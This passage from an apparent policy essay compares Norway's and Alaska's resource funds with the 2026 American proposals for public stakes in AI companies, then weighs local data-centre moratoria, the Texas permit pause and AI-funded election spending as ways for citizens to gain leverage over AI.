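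The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* put planned spending from the fund in 2026 at 579 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund's value. Spending the full 3% would have provided about 64 billion more. In the original budget proposal, fund money covered 26.8% of central government spending, according to the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. The rest had to come from sources other than oil, mainly taxes on Norwegians and the businesses that employ them, so the government still needs its people to work.

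But that need is shrinking. The fund's share of government spending rose from 21.5% in 2024 to 26.8% in the 2026 proposal. The spending rule protects the savings of future Norwegians, but it doesn't keep the government dependent on their taxes, because 3% of a growing fund can pay for a growing share of the budget. If the fund doubled while the budget stayed the same, spending 2.8% of it would cover over half the budget. A fund that owned AI shares during a long boom could reach that point much faster.

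### Alaska's fund and its dividend

Alaskans voted in 1976 to amend their state constitution and create the Permanent Fund. The amendment puts at least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other mineral income into the fund, and lets the state use the principal only for investments. As the Alaska Supreme Court recounts in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, Governor Jay Hammond argued that the revenue belonged to future generations as well as the present one. He also wanted to keep politicians from wasting it.

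The amendment doesn't promise anyone a dividend. It says that the fund's income goes to the state's general budget unless the law provides otherwise. In 1980 legislators decided to pay residents according to how long they had lived in Alaska, but the US Supreme Court struck down that plan for treating people unequally. The first dividends, $1,000 for each eligible resident, followed in 1982. A formula then set the amount:

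Dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (the fund's net income over the last five years) / (number of eligible residents)

Averaging over five years meant that one bad year on the stock market didn't eliminate the payment. By 2026 the state had paid out close to $32 billion, according to Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026). A person who got every dividend would have received $54,000 in total.

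In 2016, with the state short of money, legislators approved the usual payment, which they estimated at $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $695.65 million, so each Alaskan got $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the formula transfer the money automatically.

The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids setting aside revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted elected officials to decide priorities each year. The court held that the amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for income coming out. Without another amendment, the dividend had to "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". Legislatures and governors had followed the formula for over three decades, but that gave Alaskans no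 legal right to the money.

The formula is still law, but legislators have ignored it since the veto.

| Year | Dividend under the formula | Amount paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $2,050 | $1,022 | 50% |
| 2017 | about $2,350 | $1,100 | 47% |
| 2026 | about $3,800 | $1,200 | 32% |

The 2026 payment includes $200 to help with energy costs, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026), so the ordinary dividend was only $1,000. The fund had meanwhile grown to $91.9 billion, but the dividend did not grow with it because the state was using the income for other purposes.

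### Why voters didn't save the dividend

Alaskans want schools and low taxes as well as their payment from the fund, so the payment can be cut even though nearly every voter receives it. A 2018 law transfers money from the fund to the state treasury every year. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026) puts the latest transfer at $3.8 billion, about two thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax. The president of its senate argued in 2026 that the services this money pays for are a kind of dividend too.

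In April 2026 a state house committee proposed a dividend of about $3,800. Three minority Republicans then joined the majority to remove it from the budget, as KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports. The larger dividend would have taken nearly $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account, and one of the three, Jeremy Bynum, said the state couldn't afford it. In the senate, Bert Stedman asked whether people wanted a school for their children or large dividend cheques, according to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026).

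Spending the money on schools is defensible, but the dividend cut affects people very unequally. Losing $1,000 takes 5% of a $20,000 annual income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 one. Economists quoted by KMXT compare the cuts to a regressive tax, which takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. An income tax could raise the same sum mostly from people with high incomes, so they have a financial reason to prefer a smaller dividend.

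Even a governor who supported the full dividend couldn't restore it. As a state senator, Mike Dunleavy had sponsored bills to repay what Walker had vetoed. As governor, he asked legislators in 2026 to follow the formula, and they refused. The constitution lets a governor reduce a payment but not increase it, so Walker could halve the dividend on his own unless legislators overrode him, while Dunleavy needed their approval to raise it.

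### Work and voting

The dividend doesn't seem to have made Alaskans stop working. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on total employment, while the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that people spent the money locally, which created work for others. The result is weak evidence about a dividend large enough to live on, because Alaskans still needed their wages.

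The dividend may also have led more Alaskans to vote. In *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, Loeffler (2023) studied elections from 1978 to 2000 and found that introducing the dividend raised turnout. James, Rivera and Smith (2022) used year-to-year changes in the dividend's size to estimate that a 10% increase, about $180, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among racial minorities, the young and the poor.

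These results are modest evidence against the idea that people who live on public money become politically passive. But the extra voters did not prevent cuts to the dividend. If smaller payments also lower turnout, a cut discourages some of the people who lose most from it from voting, which makes the next cut easier.

### From oil wealth to AI wealth

Norway and Alaska both had elected governments, courts and a free press before they struck oil in the late 1960s. Many countries that now expect large profits from AI also have these institutions, so in this respect they are more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. Their institutions would at least have a chance to decide who gets the money before it became the government's main income.

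Both governments also depend on human work, a condition less likely to hold with advanced AI. Norway's government still gets most of its money from taxes on an economy in which people work. Alaska's depends far more on its fund, but the state is part of a country whose other residents work and pay taxes. According to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*, federal money covered about $4.5 billion of the $12.8 billion budget for 2026–27. Federal courts also protect Alaskans' rights, as they did when they ruled against the first dividend plan. If AI replaced most work across a whole country, its government would have no larger economy of workers to support it.

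Oil is also easier to tax because it can't move. An oil company that dislikes Norwegian taxes can leave, but the oil stays and another company can pump it. An AI company can move its headquarters, and can copy a model to computers abroad in hours. Data centres are harder to move once built, but a company can put the next one elsewhere. Instead of taxing AI companies, a country could set up a fund like Norway's and buy shares in them around the world. It would first have to find the money, which Norway got from oil, and it would rely on foreign governments to respect its ownership.

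Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. Spending the principal would take another amendment, but a simple majority of legislators can spend the accumulated earnings. An AI fund with the same rules could grow for decades while the dividend people expected to live on shrank. Writing the dividend formula into the constitution would have blocked Walker's veto, but legislators would then have had to cut services, raise taxes or use up savings to pay the dividend.

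In 2026 a family of four received $10,400 less than under the formula. Most Alaskan families could partly make up for that with wages, but people who lived on an AI dividend could not. They would have a much stronger reason to vote against anyone who cut it, as pensioners do today, but they could not go on strike if voting didn't stop the cut.

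## The American proposals of 2026 for public stakes in AI companies

Norway bought its shares with oil money, but some of the American proposals of 2026 would have AI companies hand over shares for free. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed the largest stake. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, would give the public half of every large AI company. (A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns.) OpenAI has discussed a stake of 5%, and President Donald Trump has talked about stakes without settling on a plan.

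### Half of every large AI company

Sanders's bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and other hardware that go into them, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. The threshold is based on sales, so companies that lose money would have to pay too. It is low enough to include many makers of industrial robots, although Sanders's office describes the targets as the largest AI companies.

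Companies would pay the tax in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. The existing owners would keep their shares, but their stake in the company would fall from 100% to 50%.

Although Sanders calls this a one-time tax, a company that later issued shares to investors or staff would have to issue the same number to the fund. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is then worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns $55 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. That leaves the older private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. Loans wouldn't trigger the tax, so companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead.

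A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. That is very little time for a company like Alphabet. Its search engine uses the company's AI models, so it isn't obvious where to divide the two businesses.

The U.S. Senate's official record lists the bill, S. 4825, as introduced. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won control of the new Congress in the November elections, so Sanders could reintroduce the bill with better prospects. The president could still veto it.

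Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69% supported forcing AI companies to hand half their stock to a public wealth fund. People might answer differently if reminded that their own pensions hold AI shares. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which is about $20,600 per American. Anyone with less than about $41,000 in the companies would gain more than they lost on paper, provided that the transfer didn't lower the companies' total value.

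### What the fund would pay

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office says that a yearly dividend of 5% could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But these payments would use up the whole dividend, and under the bill, the money is also meant to help with health care, education and housing.

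Raising cash is a harder problem, because the bill says that no payout may require the fund to sell shares. If the fund kept all its shares, it would depend on the dividends that companies choose to pay. To send the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders a total of $700 billion, or 5% of what the companies are worth. Growing companies usually pay far less, because they prefer to reinvest the money.

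| Value of the fund | 5% payout | Payment per person | Payment per person from company dividends of 1%, with no shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 | $206 |
| $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 | $103 |
| $68 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $10,000 | $2,000 |

The second row shows what happens if share values halve. Sanders's office says that the companies would bear such losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but it would own half of the companies' stock and so bear half of the loss. The payment would also fall quickly, because the bill averages the fund's value over only one year, whereas Alaska's formula averages its fund's income over five. If share values halved midway through a year, the payment would drop to about $770 that year and $515 the next.

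The third row shows the fund size needed for people to come close to living on the payments. Paying each person $10,000, or $40,000 for a family of four, would take a fund almost ten times the size that Sanders's office expects.

Congress would also have to approve the payment every year. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund but doesn't require it to, and the money can go to households or to public services "in such manner as Congress may provide". The same weakness let Alaska's politicians cut the state's dividend.

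### OpenAI's 5% and Trump's portfolio

Before Sanders published his bill, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) had suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. The company calls the paper's ideas "early and exploratory". In a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI wants the fund to invest in companies that use AI as well as those that make it, and says that returns could go directly to citizens. This mix would protect people better than Sanders's fund if the profits from AI went to, say, insurers and hospitals instead of developers. But OpenAI leaves governments and AI companies to work out who would put money into the fund, and Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* rightly calls the mechanisms vague.

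A more definite version appeared in July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American AI developer to give 5% of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, or $125 for each American. A 5% annual payout would give each person about $6 a year. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the payment would still be only about $100.

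Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary, and the Financial Times said a deal might need an act of Congress. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) still described the stake only as something Altman had discussed.

Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund within 90 days. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the government still hadn't released any details. The same month, Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). In November he said it was "probably not too late" for a stake in the chip company Nvidia. He announced no plan or size for the stake, according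 to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026).

His government has meanwhile bought shares in other companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. The largest stake is about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, for which the government committed $8.9 billion in August 2025. Of that, $5.7 billion came from grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid.

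The Intel stake has been very profitable on paper. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that its value reached $61 billion before a sell-off cut it to about $41 billion within weeks. The remaining gain of $32 billion is about $94 per American, but the deal doesn't entitle Americans to any payment. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that the administration's growing portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

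### Taxing AI instead of owning it

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would rely on taxes. He first wants to slow job losses with tax breaks for employers who keep their staff and insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work. If demand for human work falls permanently, he suggests a universal basic income, which taxes on AI companies or capital gains could fund. He also mentions universal capital accounts, through which each person would own investments. Sanders's bill names Anthropic as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund, but Amodei's section on tax doesn't propose one. Anthropic has promised to spend substantial money promoting a policy framework on job displacement that it released with his essay, though the main measures would still need legislation.

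A tax on profits gives a government much the same income as shares without votes. The United States already takes 21% of a company's taxable profit. If the government also owned 5% of the company, it would have a claim on 5% of the other 79%, for a total of about 25%. Congress could get the same result by raising the tax rate to 25%. Under Sanders's bill, the government's claim on an AI company's profit would be about 60%. The tax brings in cash whenever a company reports a profit, while the shares may pay nothing for years but gain in value. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that a new technology doesn't automatically need a new kind of policy, which seems right if income is the only consideration.

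The token tax proposed in *Position* would instead apply to AI use at the point of sale. (Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write.) The government would collect the tax even from a developer that made no profit or had moved its profits abroad. But developers would pass some of the cost on to users, including people who need AI advice to claim their rights. A large firm could also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where there is no sale to tax.

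Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect the best tax to change as AI advances. Once machines replace much human labour, governments could rely on taxing human consumption. If AI systems later use a growing share of resources, human consumption may become too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, because whatever a government takes now can't grow and be taxed later. Sanders's 5% payout involves the same choice between taking money now and leaving it to grow.

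A consumption tax wouldn't give rulers a reason to keep people prosperous if those people lived on public payments, because the government would only be getting back some of its own money. With a 20% tax, it would recover at most $200 of every $1,000 it paid out.

### Income and control

A dividend gives people money to spend, save or donate to a campaign, but no say in what AI companies do. A voting share gives its holder some say, even in a year without a dividend. A tax gives the government a reason to protect whatever it taxes. Workers had leverage in the hypothetical strike because the government taxed their wages. Taxes on AI would give leverage to AI companies, because the government would need them to do well. Dividends from AI shares would have the same effect.

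The government's existing stakes show that income and control can be separate. Its deal with U.S. Steel gave it a "golden share" that lets it veto some of the company's decisions but gives it no ordinary claim on profits. At Intel, it can profit from its shares but has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It may still have influence over Intel beyond these formal rights, since Trump had called for the company's chief executive to resign days before he announced the investment.

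Sanders's bill would take both income and control. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. With half the votes, it could block anything that needs a majority of shareholders, but it could not pass a proposal alone. Shareholders don't usually vote on whether to release a model or dismiss staff, so the commission would influence those decisions through the directors it chose for each company's board. Sanders wants it to have as many seats as the other owners. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals above profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

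This could be a strong form of leverage. A board half made up of public directors could refuse to replace 10,000 employees with AI, even if those employees could not strike. But the commissioners who choose those directors would hold the leverage, and citizens could neither elect nor dismiss them. The president would appoint all seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. Citizens would therefore depend on politicians to choose commissioners who would act for them. They could at least monitor the commission through its votes, which it would have to publish at least every three months.

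Universal capital accounts could give the votes to individuals. That would make it harder for one official to take control of the votes, but small shareholders rarely vote, and the firms that manage their investments often vote on their behalf.

### Who would control the commission?

The Washington Examiner put the obvious objection in a headline: *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. Reason adds that Russia has drained its wealth fund to pay for the war in Ukraine, and that rulers in Iran and Saudi Arabia have also misused theirs. According to Reason, abuse on that scale is unlikely in America, but so much money would tempt officials.

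The bill has several safeguards. No more than four commissioners may belong to the same party, they serve five-year terms, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They can't own shares in AI companies or work for one until five years after they leave. But if one party held the presidency and both chambers, its leaders would write every list, make every appointment and win every confirmation vote. Courts also might not uphold the limit on removal. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar limit for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, though that agency had a single director rather than a commission.

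This problem is worse when no law authorizes the government's stakes. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, told CBS News that Trump's government had built its portfolio of stakes without approval from Congress. Trump personally holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments. Democrats in Congress have asked for documents about several of the deals, and DeHaven expects them to look into the stakes in 2027.

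### A regulator that owns shares

DeHaven compares a government that owns companies to a referee with a stake in the teams. Axios points out that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) fears that the government would never let the companies fail.

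Voters would have the same conflict. If a safety rule lowered AI share prices by 10%, it would cut the annual $1,030 payment by $103. Someone with a good salary might accept that, but people who depended on a much larger dividend could become the strongest opponents of regulating AI.

A supporter of the bill could reply that any government that taxes AI companies already profits from them, and that Sanders's commissioners would at least have a duty to promote public safety. The bill also bans using the fund's money to rescue failing AI companies, although Congress could still rescue them with other money. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends" of such stakes.

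These replies don't help OpenAI's version much, since nobody has reported that its 5% stake would come with a duty to protect the public. Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may want a fund partly as insurance against regulation. OpenAI's idea became public days after Washington had delayed one of the company's models, but the timing is weak evidence of that motive, because OpenAI had proposed a public fund months earlier. Even without that motive, the gift could influence the regulator.

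Norway largely avoids this conflict because its fund buys shares abroad, mostly in companies that Norway doesn't regulate. The United States can't easily copy this because many of the leading AI companies are American. It could give the shares to a fund that can't vote them and leave regulation to a separate agency, but the public would then lose the control that Sanders wants.

### Companies that leave and people left out

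Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies offshore. The bill tries to prevent this by treating a company that moves abroad as American if its old shareholders keep more than half of the stock, or if its managers stay mainly in the United States along with at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets or income. A company with substantial business in its new home country can escape these rules. The rules also can't stop an engineer from founding her next company in London or Singapore. The bill's definition of an AI company doesn't exclude foreign ones, but Washington would struggle to make a Chinese developer issue half its shares to the US government.

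The bill also leaves out most of the people whose work went into AI. According to its findings, AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and its wealth must benefit humanity. But the bill would pay only people in the United States, so a novelist in Malaysia whose books helped train a model would get nothing.

Anews' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026) reports that on 25 November Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told two ministries to study such a fund, with Sanders's proposal as one model. He also described conditions that Malaysia had placed on what he called a $15 billion investment by Google. They included about $146 million for water infrastructure, or about 1% of the investment, and AI training for 1,000 young people. Malaysia can't make an American company issue it shares, so a tax on what Malaysians spend on AI would probably be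 easier for it to collect than a tax like Sanders's.

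## Competition for customers, voters and building permits

Malaysia could attach conditions to Google's investment because Google wanted to build there and Malaysia could refuse. Companies and politicians with rivals often need something ordinary people can withhold, such as money, votes or permission to build. In 2026 many American towns withheld permission to build data centres, which AI companies need even if they employ few people.

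### How rivalry gives people a say

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Charles Tilly traced much of Europe's representative government to war. A king who fell behind his neighbours could lose his throne, so he needed more soldiers and taxes. His subjects hid their wealth, dodged recruiters and rebelled, and bargaining with them was often easier than forcing them. Rulers gave assemblies a say over taxes and later offered wider rights. Tilly argued that this process failed in many newer states, which got weapons and training from foreign powers and so could build strong armies without bargaining with their taxpayers. Their rulers still had rivals but depended less on their own people to compete with them.

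Selectorate theory explains which people a ruler has to please. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, uses "selectorate" for everyone with a say in choosing the ruler, and "winning coalition" for the supporters the ruler needs to stay in office. A ruler with 100 million to spend can give a million to each member of a coalition of 100, but only 100 to each member of a coalition of a million. With the larger coalition, the ruler would do better to spend the money on a water system worth 300 to each member, which would also give everyone else clean water. If AI ran the army and the ministries, and elections no longer decided who ruled, the coalition could shrink to the few people who controlled the AI.

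Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to a firm or government that gets worse. People can leave (exit) or complain and organise (voice). A complaint carries more weight from someone who could leave. But Hirschman noticed that customers can also keep switching between competitors without getting anything better. If three phone companies all give bad service, each loses angry customers to the other two and gains about as many from them, so none has much reason to improve.

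### Companies looking for towns, towns looking for companies

Suppose a data centre site in one town is worth $50 million more to an AI company than its next-best site. The town can ask for up to $50 million in payments, noise barriers and other benefits before the company goes elsewhere. If ten other towns have equally good sites and want the project, the town can ask for almost nothing. If those ten towns refuse the project and the best remaining site is worth $200 million less, the town can ask for up to $200 million. Each town that refuses strengthens the others' bargaining position, even if they never talk to one another.

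US local governments adopted more than 300 bans and moratoria on data centers from 2023 through June 2026, the vast majority of them in 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). A moratorium is a temporary pause, usually on new applications. By September, the research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking more than 400 local measures in 17 states. Counts vary with what they include. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) counted only a little over 100 local governments with bans or restrictions in August.

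Most local restrictions on data centres are temporary. Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026) lists 32 county moratoria, 14 ordinances that regulate data centres, and four communities that don't permit them. A national tracker described in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) recorded only three permanent bans by August. Legal risk is one reason permanent bans are rare. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) argues that courts would almost certainly strike one down for excluding a legal use of land.

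New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. It lasts a year and covers those above 50 megawatts. Maine's legislature had passed one with a threshold of 20 megawatts, but the governor vetoed it (Rockefeller Institute, 2026).

### The Texas pause

Texas governor Greg Abbott called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. On 3 August 2026, three months before he faced re-election, he ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect to the grid and stopped approvals until the audit was complete. According to the governor's office (*Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026), the grid operator ERCOT had requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand. About 90% of the new requests came from data centres.

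TechSpot reported that the order exempted projects with their own power supply and those outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso. Abbott disputed the second exemption, telling The Texas Tribune that the pause was statewide because the utility commission's authority extends beyond ERCOT's grid. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, said the order was "not a moratorium on data center development"; developers could still build while they waited for a grid connection.

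Abbott closed part of the gap on 21 September by also pausing environmental permits. In *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, Cobler (2026) linked this pause to the coming election. An automated system still continued to approve some permits until regulators shut it down in October.

The pause did get companies to answer questions. The utility commission had earlier asked 377 data centre firms about their water and power use, and 28 replied. Once companies had to reply to get a grid connection, ERCOT heard from 93% of 465 projects.

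Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa on 3 November. Later that month his office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities, and the regulator resumed issuing permits before ERCOT published its findings, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre. Developers are hurrying to get permits before January, when Hinojosa takes office with a promise to pause projects until legislators pass stricter rules.

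Selectorate theory predicts roughly this behavior from a governor who needed voters only until 3 November. The reason Abbott's office gave could also be true, since he had tied the permit pause to ERCOT's review from the start.

### Cancelled, moved or merely delayed

Estimates of how much investment residents have stopped differ widely. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a count by the data service Heatmap Pro of at least $260 billion in cancellations after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives only $64 billion for the same three months. *Q1 2026* by Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, counts 75 projects worth about $130 billion from January to March, but includes delays as well as cancellations. Many developers never publish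 the size of their investment, so every total involves guesswork.

SemiAnalysis checked American data center projects one at a time and found that local moratoria are likely to delay only three, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three total about 2.3 gigawatts, or 6% of the 38 gigawatts of new American capacity the firm expects in 2027. The 6% leaves out the Texas permit pause. Most moratoria don't affect projects that already have approval. Michigan has 45 moratoria and almost no affected projects. In Brownsville, Texas, the city's moratorium doesn't apply to SpaceX's planned site because the city had removed the land from its limits.

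Both findings can be right. Residents mostly stop proposals at an early stage, while the capacity due in 2027 is largely under construction or financed. The cancellations would then reduce capacity in later years, unless developers build it elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may choose neighbouring states with weaker protections. A project that moves is still a victory for the residents who objected, but it doesn't give citizens as a whole more influence over AI.

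### What residents got in return

Some communities stopped data centre projects they opposed. Amazon dropped plans for four data centres in Northern Virginia after a public outcry, and housing will be built there instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. In Prosper, Texas, a developer withdrew its proposal hours before the town council was due to discuss it, as CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* reports.

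Others won better terms, mostly over electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that Virginia now makes large data centre operators pay for transmission lines built only for them, and that Meta agreed to a power deal in Louisiana that the utility Entergy says will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. In June, Texas Governor Abbott told regulators to make data centres fund the grid infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026).

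Such promises are hard for residents to check. Google says it will cover the full cost of powering a data centre in Monrovia, Indiana, but critics fear that customers will end up paying for $74 million of transmission upgrades. California passed seven laws in September, mainly about disclosure, environmental studies and protecting the grid. La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* reports that cities kept adopting moratoria because disclosure alone didn't satisfy residents.

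Nearly all these concessions compensate people for living near a data centre or sharing a grid with it, so they don't help a bookkeeper in another state who loses her job to the software it runs. Residents could in principle demand a share of the profits, as the South Korean chip workers did, but that money would also go to the town rather than to her.

### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). The median vote for restriction was about 77%. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters overturned four city council decisions to rezone land for a data centre, even though the deal had reportedly collapsed months before.

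People are more likely to oppose a data centre the closer it would be to their home. A New Jersey poll found voters evenly split on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. Ballot measures to create procedural rules, such as requiring a public vote on large developments, did much worse than measures on particular projects. Yet a general right to vote on future projects would give residents more lasting leverage than defeating one of them.

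In larger races, Hinojosa campaigned against data centres in Texas and Sherrod Brown did so in Ohio's Senate race, and both defeated Republican incumbents. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* adds that the new Democratic governor of Georgia ran partly on a moratorium.

Estimates of how much AI and data centres influenced voters depend on how pollsters ask. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a survey paid for by OpenAI, only 3% named data centres as their most important issue. The pollsters in that survey also asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". When the other half were first given the chance to say there had been no influence, only 33% reported any. Corruption and the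 cost of living mattered to far more people. Still, a candidate could lose a close race by ignoring an issue that moves even a few per cent of voters.

### What AI money bought

Two opposing networks of political groups spent heavily on the same elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Amodei, wants stricter rules. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First spent more than $63 million.

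The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. He lost in June. The race shows that backing AI regulation can attract powerful enemies, but the side that spent less won, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of money alone.

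Leading the Future supported 48 candidates, of whom 41 won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's higher success rate mostly reflects its preference for safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed election records shortly before polling day and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's allies did badly when they took risks. They spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

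Winning candidates don't always do what their backers hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But a donor who only wants to block a federal law has an easier task, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate.

OpenAI's staff also had some influence. After the Bores race, many of them objected to Brockman's political donations, and he dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Skilled AI researchers can easily find work at a rival company, so their complaints carry more weight than a warehouse worker's would.

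The two networks gave voters a well-funded debate about how strictly to regulate AI. But both promote AI, so people who wanted much less of it had little to gain from the contest.

### Laws that companies came to accept

State legislators have also got AI companies to accept some regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut the models down and made it easier to sue the developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

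Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without those two provisions. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn about such risks. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, and OpenAI and Meta responded favourably afterwards. Bores's law in New York, signed that December, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

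It is hard to say how much of this acceptance came from public pressure. The leading developers already published safety policies, and they may prefer one mild law in a large state to many different state laws. Rivalry between companies probably helped, because a company that already meets a standard loses little when the law imposes it on everyone, while a less careful competitor has to catch up. Legislators can therefore gain an ally in the industry, but mainly for rules that at least one large company can easily follow. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's help.

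### Competition that removes people

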